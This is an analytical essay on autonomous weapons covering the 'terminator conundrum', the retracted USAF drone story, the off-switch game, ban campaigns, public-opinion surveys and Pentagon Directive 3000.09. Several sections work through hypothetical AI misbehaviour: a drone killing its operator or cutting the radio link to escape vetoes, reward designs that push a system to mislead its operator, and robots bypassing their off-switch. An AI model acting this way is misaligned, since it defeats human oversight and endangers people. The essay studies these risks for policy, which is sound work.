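Paul Selva, an Air Force general and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, brought *Terminator* into official language. In January 2016 he told an audience at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that the country was close to having to decide whether unmanned systems might attack on their own, which raised what he called the "terminator conundrum". According to the transcript, Brookings' *Trends in Military Technology and the Future Force* (2016), he asked how anyone would know what is in the mind of a machine that can kill and has its own intelligence, if it has a mind. He also asked how they would document it and know "with certainty what it's going to do".

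Testers and lawyers could have asked the same questions, and Selva did not suggest that the machine would turn on its makers. His host, Michael O'Hanlon, objected that a sea mine already detonates by itself when it detects the right sound. Selva answered that such weapons are "robotic, but not intelligent". An engineer specifies the signature that sets off the mine, and others test it until they know precisely what it will do. With artificial intelligence, Selva said, he might tell a weapon to learn the signature and then identify the target, but he would leave the decision to attack to a human.

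The film reference was more memorable than these distinctions. Breaking Defense's *The Terminator Conundrum* (2016) illustrated Selva's remarks with a robot army from the third film. By August, Washington Examiner's *‘Terminator conundrum’* was using the phrase differently, for the prospect that adversaries would build weapons that decide to kill. Selva said at the same event that some would do so regardless of the law. Garamone (2016), writing for the Defense Department's news service, began with a defence network that becomes self-aware and attacks humanity. In another copy of the story, *DoD Studies ‘Terminator’ Weapons Conundrum, Selva Says*, Selva's actual concern is that a treaty-breaker would create "something like a Terminator" with no conscience, a description that an enemy's obedient weapon would fit.

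At a Senate committee hearing in July 2017, a senator asked Selva about keeping a human in the decision to kill. Selva replied that the military should keep its ethical rules, or it might release robots "that we don't know how to control". IBTimes UK added the idea of sentience in its headline, *Sentient killer robots could go rogue, warns top US general*. Over eighteen months, a question about testing had become a warning of revolt, although the machines had not changed.

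Pentagon officials usually answered the fear of Skynet by promising that a human would have the final say over lethal force. But Richard Danzig, a former Navy Secretary, argued in an account quoted by OODA Loop that simple error by people and machines together was far more likely than a hostile AI, and that decisions would probably reach the operator too late. He wanted designers to build in safeguards from the start.

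### The drone that "killed its operator"

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, warned against relying too much on AI, partly because it is easy to deceive. He then gave an example, reported by Robinson and Bridgewater in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, of the unexpected strategies AI can find.

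In Hamilton's account, a drone in a simulation earned points for finding and destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes refused permission. The drone "killed the operator." The trainers then taught it that killing the operator would lose it points, so it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders. Hamilton told the story as something that had happened, and used "we" for the trainers. Robinson and Bridgewater asked in their heading for the story whether Skynet was already here.

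The drone in the story was semi-autonomous, so it had exactly the protection that Pentagon officials had been promising.

Excerpts spread on Twitter within days. Defence Connect's *Skynet goes rogue* treated the episode as a real test, and an Instagram video said that the drone "had a mind of its own". According to Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, the Society added a correction to its report on 2 June. Hamilton now said that he "misspoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had never tested a weaponised AI in this way and would not need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome".

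Air Force spokeswoman Ann Stefanek denied that any such simulation had taken place and called Hamilton's comments "anecdotal", according to Defense One's *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023). Many news outlets carried the denial, including Al Arabiya in *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that ‘killed’ operator* (2023). Fact-checkers were still dealing with copies of the original claim on Facebook, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. Hamilton's remark about how easily an enemy can deceive AI attracted far less attention, although there was real evidence for it.

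The correction settles what happened, which was nothing. Whether such a thing could happen is a separate matter, and a little arithmetic shows why Hamilton found it plausible. Suppose that the drone finds ten targets worth 10 points each and the operator vetoes four of the attacks. (The numbers are invented.)

| What the drone does | No penalty | Penalty of 50 for harming the operator |
|---|---|---|
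| Obeys all four vetoes | 6 × 10 = 60 | 60 |
| Kills the operator and attacks all ten targets | 10 × 10 = 100 | 100 − 50 = 50 |
| Cuts the radio link and attacks all ten targets | 100 | 100 |

With the penalty, killing the operator earns less than obeying, but cutting the link still earns 40 points more than obeying. The designers could penalize that too, but the software might then score best by firing before the veto arrived. They would have to anticipate every way around the veto and attach a penalty of more than 40 points to each.

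They could also change what earns points. If only approved attacks count, the drone gains nothing by killing its operator, which removes the motive in Hamilton's story. It would then score highest by getting all ten attacks approved, which it might manage by sending a misleading picture of the four doubtful targets. They could also give the drone points for obeying. At 10 points for each veto it respects, obedience and disobedience both earn 100, so the score gives it no reason to prefer either. At 11 points, it would score highest by proposing ten attacks that the operator was sure to refuse, for a total of 110.

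The arithmetic shows only which behaviour the score rewards. Software trained by trial and error would learn that behaviour only if it happened to try it and earned points as a result. Somebody would have to include the operator in the simulator as an object the drone could destroy, and let the run continue afterwards. If the operator's death ended the run, the drone would easily score more by obeying. Hamilton described none of this, so his story shows little more than that the outcome is "plausible".

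Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects more broadly that a chess program searches only among chess moves and its goal has no meaning outside them, so no amount of computing power would lead it to resist being unplugged. This is a good answer to Omohundro's example if the robot is an ordinary chess program. It is less convincing for a military drone, which has to plan around jamming and broken links and so needs some representation of the radio that carries its orders. Software that can plan how to maintain that radio link already has most of what it would need to plan how to cut it.

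### Why an uncertain machine would wait

In the drone story, a veto can only reduce the drone's score. Russell and three colleagues looked for a design in which a veto would be useful to the machine. They wanted the machine to be uncertain about what its objective should be, so that an order to stop would give it information about that objective.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied the simplest possible case. A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount U to a human. The robot's aim is to benefit the human, but it does not know U, which may be negative. It has three choices:

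1. It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The human lets it go ahead if U is positive and switches it off otherwise, so the result is whichever is larger, U or 0.

Writing E for the average over everything the robot thinks possible, the main result is

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. The inequality holds because the larger of U and 0 is always at least U and at least 0, so its average is at least the average of U and at least 0.

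Suppose a drone of this kind has found some trucks. It estimates a 0.6 probability that they belong to the enemy, which would make an attack worth +10, and a 0.4 probability that they are friendly, which would make an attack worth −20.

Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

Switch off: 0

Wait for the operator: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is better by 6 points. Hamilton's drone lost 10 points from a veto, but a veto saves this drone from losing 20. This drone would have no reason to attack the relay truck, because the truck carries information the drone can use.

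The advantage of waiting shrinks as the estimated chance that the trucks are hostile rises. If the drone calculates a 95 per cent chance, acting at once is worth 8.5 and waiting is worth 9.5, a gain of 1. The gain falls to zero at 100 per cent.

All this assumes an operator who never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off-switch. In the drone's case, let the operator make the wrong decision a fraction e of the time, whatever the stakes. For the drone that is 95 per cent sure, waiting is then worth

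9.5 × (1 − e) − 1 × e = 9.5 − 10.5e

which falls below 8.5 once e exceeds about 0.095. An operator who is wrong one time in ten is already too unreliable for this drone, and it would do better to bypass the person. The drone that is only 60 per cent sure would go on waiting until the operator was wrong about 43 per cent of the time, and after that it would switch itself off. A tired crew that approves whatever the screen shows could easily be wrong one time in ten.

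This weakness remains in later work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and finds that the original paper's assumptions about both are typically unrealistic. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot again has less reason to let people switch it off when it is too certain of what they want and knows they are irrational.

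Several other assumptions could fail in a war. The game has no penalty for waiting, but a ship under missile attack may have only seconds. If the 60-per-cent drone loses more than 6 points by waiting, it no longer has a reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also treat the human's decision as the robot's only source of information about U. They concede that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. Their game also has no enemy who could forge orders. A forged order would mislead a machine that treats every order as evidence of what its owners want.

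The game's largest assumption is that the robot already aims at the human's benefit and is unsure what that is. A drone trained to collect points for missile sites meets neither condition. Someone would have to build software with the right aim and the right doubts, which is a harder version of the problem of specifying goals. Doubt also makes a machine less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots with more uncertainty than the facts justified had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions they had to choose from. Such caution would make drones much less useful to an army that wanted them to pick targets from a whole front line, and the army might well prefer machines with less doubt.

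## The case against autonomous weapons that work as intended

Many of the people who campaigned for a ban on autonomous weapons would still have wanted it if the weapons never broke down, could not be hacked and always stopped when an operator told them to. Some of their arguments rely on error, but others apply to a weapon that does exactly what its owners want, and a few get stronger as the weapon gets better.

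### The 2012 report

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and a law clinic at Harvard published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before armies acquired them. *Shaking the Foundations*, a follow-up by the same two organisations, describes it as the first major report on the subject from civil society. In its announcement, Human Rights Watch (2012) gave two main reasons for a ban. The weapons would lack the human qualities that provide "legal and non-legal checks on the killing of civilians", and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable would weaken the law's power to deter.

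The legal checks are rules that soldiers must apply before they fire, such as the duty to tell civilians from combatants. A man who runs towards a checkpoint may be attacking it, or he may be chasing his child. A robot that shoots the father has made an error, but every part of it may be working to specification, because nobody knows how to specify the difference. Its owners would know about this limit before they deployed it. Better sensors and software could in principle resolve the objection, as Arkin hoped.

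The non-legal checks on soldiers include compassion and reluctance to kill. Soldiers sometimes refuse a dictator's order to fire on a crowd in their own capital. A robot working as intended would fire, so its reliability would remove this check.

Accountability arguments like Sparrow's start from a death for which someone should be held responsible. They depend partly on error, because they would have little force against a weapon that never killed anyone unlawfully. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) distinguish contingent objections, which better technology could remove, from non-contingent ones, which would remain however much it improved. They think objections about responsibility can be of either kind, depending on whether the complaint is about legal liability or justice.

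*Losing Humanity* also appealed to the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war that directs states to consider the "dictates of the public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. By this argument, a weapon could be unlawful simply because people find it abhorrent, which made opinion polls about killer robots a kind of legal evidence.

### Killing without a decision

Suppose a drone finds an enemy sentry, armed and awake, and kills him. The sentry was a lawful target, the drone identified him correctly, and nobody else was hurt. People who object on grounds of human dignity still think he was wronged, because the drone matched him to a pattern and no one considered whether he should die. A human soldier might have looked at him and spared him. The political scientist Frank Sauer, whom Rosendorf and colleagues quote, writes that a machine that takes a life "has no conception of what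 its action means".

Critics find the idea of dignity too vague to settle the matter. They add that soldiers often kill without much reflection, and that it may make no difference to the victim whether a person or a machine fired. They also argue that if autonomous weapons hit fewer civilians, this matters more than an affront to the dignity of the people the weapons do hit.

Older weapons, such as artillery shells, have no conception of anything either. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that a gunner chose where to send the shell, although the gunner may have seen only coordinates. The argument is therefore strongest against weapons that search for people. It has little force against the Harpy, which searches for radars, but it also counts against the ordinary landmine.

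### Obedient weapons in the wrong hands

In July 2015 AI researchers released an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. By January 2016, 3,037 AI and robotics researchers and more than 17,000 other people had signed it, according to the website of the campaign Stop Killer Robots. The signatories predicted that if any major power pressed ahead, autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because they need no rare or expensive materials. They said the weapons would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. They also described the weapons as ideal for assassinations and for killing members of a particular ethnic group.

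A warlord who wants to kill ten thousand people with rifles needs many helpers, some of whom may desert or talk. Remotely piloted drones still need pilots. With drones that find their own victims, a few people could do it, and the number of dead would depend mainly on how many drones they could afford. Greater accuracy would make the drones more dangerous. This could all happen without a drone escaping anyone's control. If terrorists stole the drones from an army, that would be adversarial capture, but a warlord who buys them is their owner.

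The letter mentions neither malfunctions nor machines that turn on their makers, although two of its signatories, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, had warned in 2014 that advanced AI might threaten humanity. Asaro's emphasis had also changed. In 2010 he had argued from the risk of a nuclear war started by mistake, but his essay supporting the letter, published in Scientific American, was titled *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction*.

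If autonomous weapons are cheap and need no special materials, as the letter says, a ban is harder to enforce, because a treaty will not stop a determined warlord from building some. The signatories pointed out that chemists and biologists had supported successful bans on chemical and biological weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons could work similarly by keeping major powers from mass-producing them, so that a warlord would have to build his own instead of buying them.

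### Flash war

Two weapons that work perfectly can also cause a disaster together. The idea of a flash war comes from the stock market's flash crash of 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. In a flash war, two armies' automated weapons systems would react to each other in the same way.

Say that countries A and B each guard a disputed strait with autonomous drones, which answer any attack within two seconds. A's government wants clashes to fade, so its system replies with 0.8 times the force it has just faced. B's government believes that only a stronger reply deters, and has chosen 1.5. A's engineers test their system against a copy of itself. Each round of attack and reply shrinks the fighting by about a third, since 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and they are satisfied. But when A meets B, each round multiplies it:

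0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2

A round takes four seconds. If the first clash involves 10 drones, then after 25 rounds, or 100 seconds, the next attack involves

10 × 1.2²⁵ ≈ 950 drones

(All these numbers are invented.) A supervisor who needs two minutes to find out what is happening will be too late. If A had chosen 0.6 instead of 0.8, the product of its number and B's would have been 0.9 and the fighting would have died out, but A couldn't have known that because B keeps its number secret.

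None of the three causes fits this case well. Neither system has a fault, no outsider has seized or deceived one, and neither has an aim of its own. Each strike hits a target the system's owners wanted to hit, so there has been no unintended engagement, even though nobody intended the war.

Both governments could understand the arithmetic and still keep their settings, because the side that slowed down to let people think might lose more drones in the first minute. The first flash war might be called a malfunction because neither government foresaw the situation, but that reason would not cover a war that both knew could happen. Neither side's engineers can be confident of fixing the problem, since the growth depends on two numbers and they know only one. A stock exchange can halt trading for everyone after a crash, but no one has the authority to halt both armies.

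Flash war, like betrayal, is so far hypothetical. Scholars take it seriously partly because speed is a main attraction of these weapons. Rosendorf and colleagues note that some expect speed to give an advantage in combat, while others expect it to reduce armies' control and increase the risk of unintended escalation.

### Why the campaign asked for human control

| Argument | Does it lean on error? | What a more accurate weapon would change |
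|---|---|---|
| The laws of war | Yes, on a machine's poor judgement of people and situations | It could answer the argument |
| Accountability | Partly, because someone must have died wrongly | There would be fewer such deaths, but each would be as hard to answer for |
| Human dignity | No | Nothing |
| Misuse by the owner and cheap mass killing | No | It would make the danger worse |
| Flash war | No | Nothing, and a faster weapon would make the danger worse |

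Governments could deal with error by setting a tolerance level of the kind Simpson and Müller proposed and approving any weapon that met it. But nobody can set a tolerance level for an affront to dignity, and a limit on mistakes would permit an assassination drone that was accurate enough. People who held these objections therefore wanted a prohibition, and they wanted it early. When the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began in April 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) warned that investment and new military doctrine would soon make the weapons impossible to stop.

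The campaign had grown out of smaller groups. Noel Sharkey and other scientists and philosophers had been warning about autonomous weapons through the International Committee for Robot Arms Control since 2009. According to *The SkyNet factor* (2014), an article by the political scientist Charli Carpenter in Good Authority, the first non-governmental organisation to call for a ban was Article 36, which specialises in weapons and humanitarian law. Article 36 compared autonomous weapons with existing weapons that go off when a victim comes near and so can rarely tell soldiers from civilians. In May 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, also called for national moratoria.

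A ban has to describe what it forbids, and "autonomous" was a poor description. Most accounts credit Article 36 with describing instead what people must keep doing, which it called meaningful human control. When diplomats met in Geneva in May 2014, campaigners were pressing for such control over all targeting decisions. The 2015 open letter used the phrase to specify which weapons should be banned.

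With this standard, campaigners want a person to decide even when the machine gets everything right. That role is closer to what Scharre calls the moral agent than to his fail-safe, who is there in case the machine gets something wrong. A person who decides on an attack can be held accountable for it, and might choose not to go through with it. Requiring human decisions would also slow a flash war enough for governments to talk, and a massacre would again need many people willing to take part.

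The standard of meaningful human control is weakest against misuse, because a dictator with loyal operators could meet it while carrying out a massacre. Preventing that would require limits on who may have the weapons at all, which may be why the campaign has kept asking for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) repeated the call a week before states met to review the existing convention.

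### The Terminator in the headlines

Critics attributed the campaign's appeal partly to fear. Greg McNeal accused it in Forbes of using scare tactics. The writer Joshua Foust, whom Carpenter quotes on the world politics blog Duck of Minerva, thought that people feared autonomous weapons partly because American films and television had taught them to. At the 2014 meeting in Geneva, Arkin complained of "pathos" and "hype". Even Scharre, who took the dangers of these weapons seriously, wrote that he was "continually struck by how much the Terminator films influence debate", according to the Estonian think tank ICDS (2018). He wondered whether people would fear the weapons at all if James Cameron had never made the films.

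Carpenter interviewed leading advocates and attended the campaign's main events for *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016). Her account in Good Authority reverses the order of events that critics assumed. Journalists were already using *Terminator* and *Battlestar Galactica* to illustrate stories about military robots in 2007. Established disarmament groups refused when Sharkey's committee first asked them for help, because they feared people would dismiss the subject as science fiction.

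Campaigners joined in later and took the name "killer robots" because they expected to hear it anyway. Marc Garlasco, a veteran of such campaigns, explained the tactic with a line from *Game of Thrones*, "if someone calls you a name you make it your armor". Campaigners used the term "fully autonomous weapons" instead in reports and in talks with governments. Their mascot was a friendly robot called David Wreckham. Carpenter heard no campaigner mention *Terminator* or *Robocop* from the floor in Geneva. Nils Melzer, an expert who promised an objective view, did open his slides with a picture from *Terminator 2*. Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator, said that the campaign had explicitly ruled out the Terminator as its subject in its first press release.

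This evidence is good on what campaigners argued, but weaker on why the public listened. Carpenter was sympathetic to the campaign and relied partly on its leaders' own account of their motives. They also avoided science fiction less consistently than she suggests. Her 2016 article cites two pieces by Wareham from 2014, "Robocop Hits the Right Messages" on the campaign's website and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots" on that of Human Rights Watch, so newspaper editors were not responsible for the titles. The second piece appeared days before the Geneva meeting.

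Both readings can be partly right, because the press coverage and the calls for a ban may have had different causes. The rebellion image helped the campaign attract reporters, and Carpenter herself thought the campaign's name had been chosen mainly to engage the media and seemed to have worked. But neither Human Rights Watch's 2012 announcement nor the 2015 open letter cited a machine revolt as a reason to ban the weapons. Fear of error more likely drove the calls for a ban, since the 2012 report's legal case depended on it.

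### What the surveys measured

If the name "killer robots" frightened people into opposing the weapons, a survey that avoided the name should have found less opposition. Carpenter tested this in 2013 with 1,000 Americans, recruited through the polling company YouGov. Half of them answered questions about "autonomous weapons" and half about "killer robots". A majority opposed the weapons, nearly 40 per cent of all respondents were strongly opposed, and the wording made almost no difference, as she reported on Duck of Minerva. The difference was within the margin of error. With about 55 per cent opposed and 500 people in each group, that margin is roughly

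1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.06

so the survey could have missed an effect of a few percentage points, but probably not a large one.

Kevin Young and Carpenter published a fuller experiment in 2018, which they summarised for Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular films and series they had seen, including several about killer robots. To bring the films to mind, they put these questions before the ones about autonomous weapons for half the sample, and after them for the rest. Neither the order nor the label "killer robots" had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, especially if the film questions came first. Young and Carpenter call this effect strong, but they found it only among the keenest fans.

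That last result revised Carpenter's 2014 report, which had found no significant effect of film viewing. It is also less secure than the others, because the researchers could randomize who heard about films first but not who had spent years watching them, and keen fans may differ from other people in many ways. Scharre's question about James Cameron also remains open. Almost everyone in the comparison group had grown up with the same films, and asking about the Terminator later in a survey does not produce a group of Americans who have never heard of it.

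Michael Horowitz changed the circumstances instead of the name. In his experiment, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), one group of Americans answered a question much like Carpenter's, with no context. Of these, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and 15 per cent were unsure. Other groups read that the weapons would protect American troops or would be used in an attack, and that they were or were not more effective than the alternatives. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) gives the results of what is evidently the same experiment. Support was 61 per cent when the weapons protected troops and worked better. It was 41 per cent when they were used to attack and worked no better, which is close to the 38 per cent support without any context.

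Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that the weapons violated the public conscience. Carpenter objected in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that he had tested only circumstances favourable to the weapons. No one in the experiment read about a robot that malfunctioned or killed civilians. She also argued that people are supposed to follow their conscience even when ignoring it has practical advantages, so those who accept the weapons when their own troops are in danger may still object to them morally. She added that his respondents were a convenience sample and did not represent the country.

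In his reply, *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016), Horowitz denied that he had tried to measure the public conscience. He had left out unfavourable circumstances because Carpenter had already found opposition without them, and he expected them to increase it. He also criticised her method because people who dislike all weapons will tell a pollster that they oppose autonomous ones, whether or not they object to autonomy itself. The two agreed more than their exchange suggests, since the results from his group without context confirmed her finding of general opposition, and her criticism assumed his finding that context changes people's views.

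Rosendorf and colleagues removed that weakness by making people choose between two weapons. In June 2022 they told 999 Americans about a planned strike on an insurgent camp in a Nigerian village and asked whether the commander should use a remotely controlled drone or an autonomous one. Without further information, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. Another group read that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, which doubled the odds of choosing it. When a third group read that the autonomous drone was slightly less likely to make this mistake, the odds rose about tenfold again. Starting from 7 per cent, those ratios work out at

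0.07 ÷ 0.93 × 2.01 ≈ 0.15, or about 13 per cent

0.15 × 10.24 ≈ 1.5, or about 60 per cent

A much larger advantage in accuracy added no significant further support, so a sizeable minority held out however well the drone performed.

In a separate survey of 300 people, respondents guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify its target 55 per cent of the time and the remotely controlled one 37 per cent. Much of the opposition therefore seems to come from people expecting errors. Telling people that officers would be accountable for unlawful deaths made no detectable difference. In another survey of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference between the drones in terms of dignity, although 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing.

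In a 2020 Ipsos survey of many countries for Human Rights Watch, 66 per cent of opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line, and only 42 per cent worried about technical malfunctions. These opponents may sincerely hold the moral objection and still drop it when a small gain in accuracy would spare civilians. *Morally Opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2020) also found that moral concerns persisted in two waves of a large American election survey, but that the strength of people's convictions varied.

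None of these experiments studied a government making a decision, and nearly all the respondents were Americans judging a hypothetical war. The experiments can show that public opinion would probably shift if leaders described the weapons as accurate and necessary, but not how far diplomats listened to the public or whether films influenced the diplomats themselves. Rosendorf and colleagues nevertheless advise campaigners to combine the argument from accidents with the moral one. They expect that if autonomous weapons become better than people at telling civilians from fighters, the public will want them, and a ban that campaigners had defended mainly by pointing to errors will lose its support.

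## How US policy and UN talks wrote the causes of failure into rules

In November 2012, the same month Human Rights Watch called for a ban, the US Department of Defense issued its first policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. It set out how officials should design, test and approve the weapons so that unintended engagements would be rarer and less harmful, but it banned nothing outright. A revised version replaced it in January 2023. Diplomats in Geneva have worked on international rules for twelve years and still have no treaty. The American directive covers malfunction and capture in some detail, the recent UN drafts cover mostly malfunction, and neither does much to guard against a machine that resists its operators.

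### One definition for every failure

The directive defines a failure as an actual or perceived loss of intended functionality, or an inability "to perform as intended or designed". It then lists possible causes, in almost identical terms in the two versions. The list starts with human error, problems in how people and machines interact, malfunctions, degraded communications and coding errors. The same list then names enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, spoofing and decoys, and ends with unanticipated situations on the battlefield.

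The list of causes is open-ended. The definition would cover a machine that pursued its own aim, because the machine would not be performing as intended, but none of the listed causes resembles this.

In 2023 the Pentagon added a sentence defining minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, rather than never firing. This is close to the tolerance level that Simpson and Müller proposed, and like theirs it suits malfunction much better than capture.

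### What became of "loss of control"

The 2012 version warns of unintended engagements and of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", which means capture. The full phrase appears only three times, while "loss of control of the system" appears eight times without the last three words, always in the enclosures on testing, approval and responsibilities.

The shorter phrase is probably an abbreviation, since the enclosure on testing refers back to the paragraph that has the full phrase. But its meaning is much wider. Even with no intruder involved, a drone is out of control if its radio fails or it does not follow orders. An official who read only the enclosure on senior approval could therefore conclude that the Pentagon was guarding against runaway machines.

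The 2023 version replaces "loss of control" with "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system", which is clearer and covers more kinds of attack. For example, an enemy who broadcasts false satellite signals interferes with a drone without taking control of it, because the army's own software is still flying the drone.

The new wording fits a disloyal insider badly, because a technician who takes a bribe and uses a valid login to send out a harmful update is an authorised party. It also excludes betrayal by the machine itself, since a machine with its own aim is not a "party" in any ordinary legal sense. The careless shorthand of 2012 could have covered such a machine if read very broadly.

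### What a weapon has to pass

All autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A human need not approve each attack, because a commander also exercises judgment when deciding where and when to launch the weapon. The more specific requirements are easiest to understand when applied to the drone that burned its own army's trucks.

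In the malfunction version, snow confused the drone's navigation and a software update disabled the friendly beacons. The directive requires tests in realistic conditions, which might have included snow. It also requires new tests after any software change, to confirm that "critical safety features have not been degraded". These should have revealed the problem with the beacons. A third rule requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the time its commander intended and, since 2023, within the intended area as well, or else break off or ask an operator. This rule would not have helped, because the drone had miscalculated its position as inside that area.

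The directive calls for anti-tamper mechanisms, which would slow enemy engineers taking apart a crashed drone, and for repeated cyber testing. Software that uses AI has to withstand adversarial attacks and spoofing. The weapon must function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries", and the 2023 version adds that these adversaries will be "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". After fielding, officials have to watch for changes that call for more testing against interference. If the military modifies an approved weapon and expects substantially different countermeasures, the weapon needs approval again. These procedures allow for an enemy who learns, although the definition of failure treats the enemy as just one cause among others.

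It is less certain whether the Pentagon can carry out the requirements of Directive 3000.09, given the gaps in testing that DARPA's SABER programme is meant to fill. Testing under the 2012 version was expected to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, but under the 2023 version it is expected only to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs (the post General Selva held) examine the design and test plans. At the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering, and the officials examine results. They check, for example, that the tests allowed for enemy action and that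 operators understand the weapon's limits.

Four groups of weapons skip this review, though they still have to pass the tests:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles with people aboard against sudden or massed attacks
- supervised weapons that defend crewless vehicles and vessels, a group added in 2023
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

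The supervised weapons may select only equipment as targets, not people. An American version of the Harpy would need the senior review. New versions of the Phalanx gun and the Patriot would be exempt, although Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. The exemption fits Scharre's reasons for accepting such weapons, but it does not depend on how often a type of weapon has gone wrong.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version excluded the legal review from this waiver. The 2023 paragraph on waivers lacks that exception, though another paragraph still requires a legal review of each weapon.

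### A weapon that resists being switched off

In the third version of the story, the drone destroyed the relay truck because the truck carried recall orders. The clause closest to this case is the "governable" principle, one of the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020 and wrote into the 2023 directive. It requires the Pentagon to be able to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Before a weapon is fielded, testers must also show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unexpected behaviour.

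A weapon that could defeat its own off-switch would violate the governable principle, so officials could not knowingly field one. But no clause requires them to check whether a weapon can do this. The directive calls for clear procedures for switching functions off and for operators trained to use them. An army could satisfy it with a trial in which someone presses the button and the drone lands. It would not have to test whether the drone would still land if landing lowered its score, or whether the drone's planning software could access the switch.

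The directive requires an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", which might uncover resistance by the weapon. The 2012 version attributed such behaviour to the effects of complex environments on the weapon, which suggests that the term covered ordinary surprises rather than resistance. The revised version omits this explanation, so testers may look for resistance but are not required to.

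Oddly, the clause that would have helped most was in the older version, and its drafters were probably thinking of jamming and broken radios. It covered semi-autonomous weapons on crewless vehicles. If such a weapon lost its communications, it could not go on to select and attack targets that no operator had chosen. Colonel Hamilton's imaginary drone earned 60 points by obeying its operator and 100 by cutting the radio link and attacking all ten targets. Under this clause, a drone that cut the link could attack only the six targets its operator had approved:

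6 × 10 = 60

Cutting the link would then bring no advantage, as long as the planning software could not change the part of the drone that enforced the rule.

The 2023 version dropped this clause. A drone designed to find new targets after losing its link now counts as having an autonomous mode, so it goes to the senior officials for review. They could already approve exceptions under the old rules, so the practical difference may be small.

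It would be unfair to blame the drafters for failing to regulate a weapon that nobody had seen. In October 2026, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn went further in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, arguing that autonomous weapons and the safety of the most advanced AI "are about different problems". That is true of the Harpy, because its software has no plan that a recall order could disrupt.

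### An overdue revision and a new command

The directive is under revision. In June 2026 President Trump told the armed forces and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). A national security memorandum he signed that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomous weapons. By late September the Pentagon had published no new version, according to a dispatch from the Chinese news agency Xinhua that relays Washington Post reporting (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). The 2023 text was still the latest public version, and its replacement was overdue. Tan had argued in July that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than start again.

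Congress may also intervene. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). A Senate panel then approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons (Arms Control Association, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). In late October Congress was still considering safeguards (Price, 2026, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry*). A law would bind the Pentagon more firmly than the directive, which the Pentagon can rewrite by itself.

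On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Combatant commands direct operations, and most rely on the Army, Navy and other services to buy and test their equipment. Hegseth wants this one to have its own "service-like authorities" so that it can unite the military's scattered drone projects under a four-star officer.

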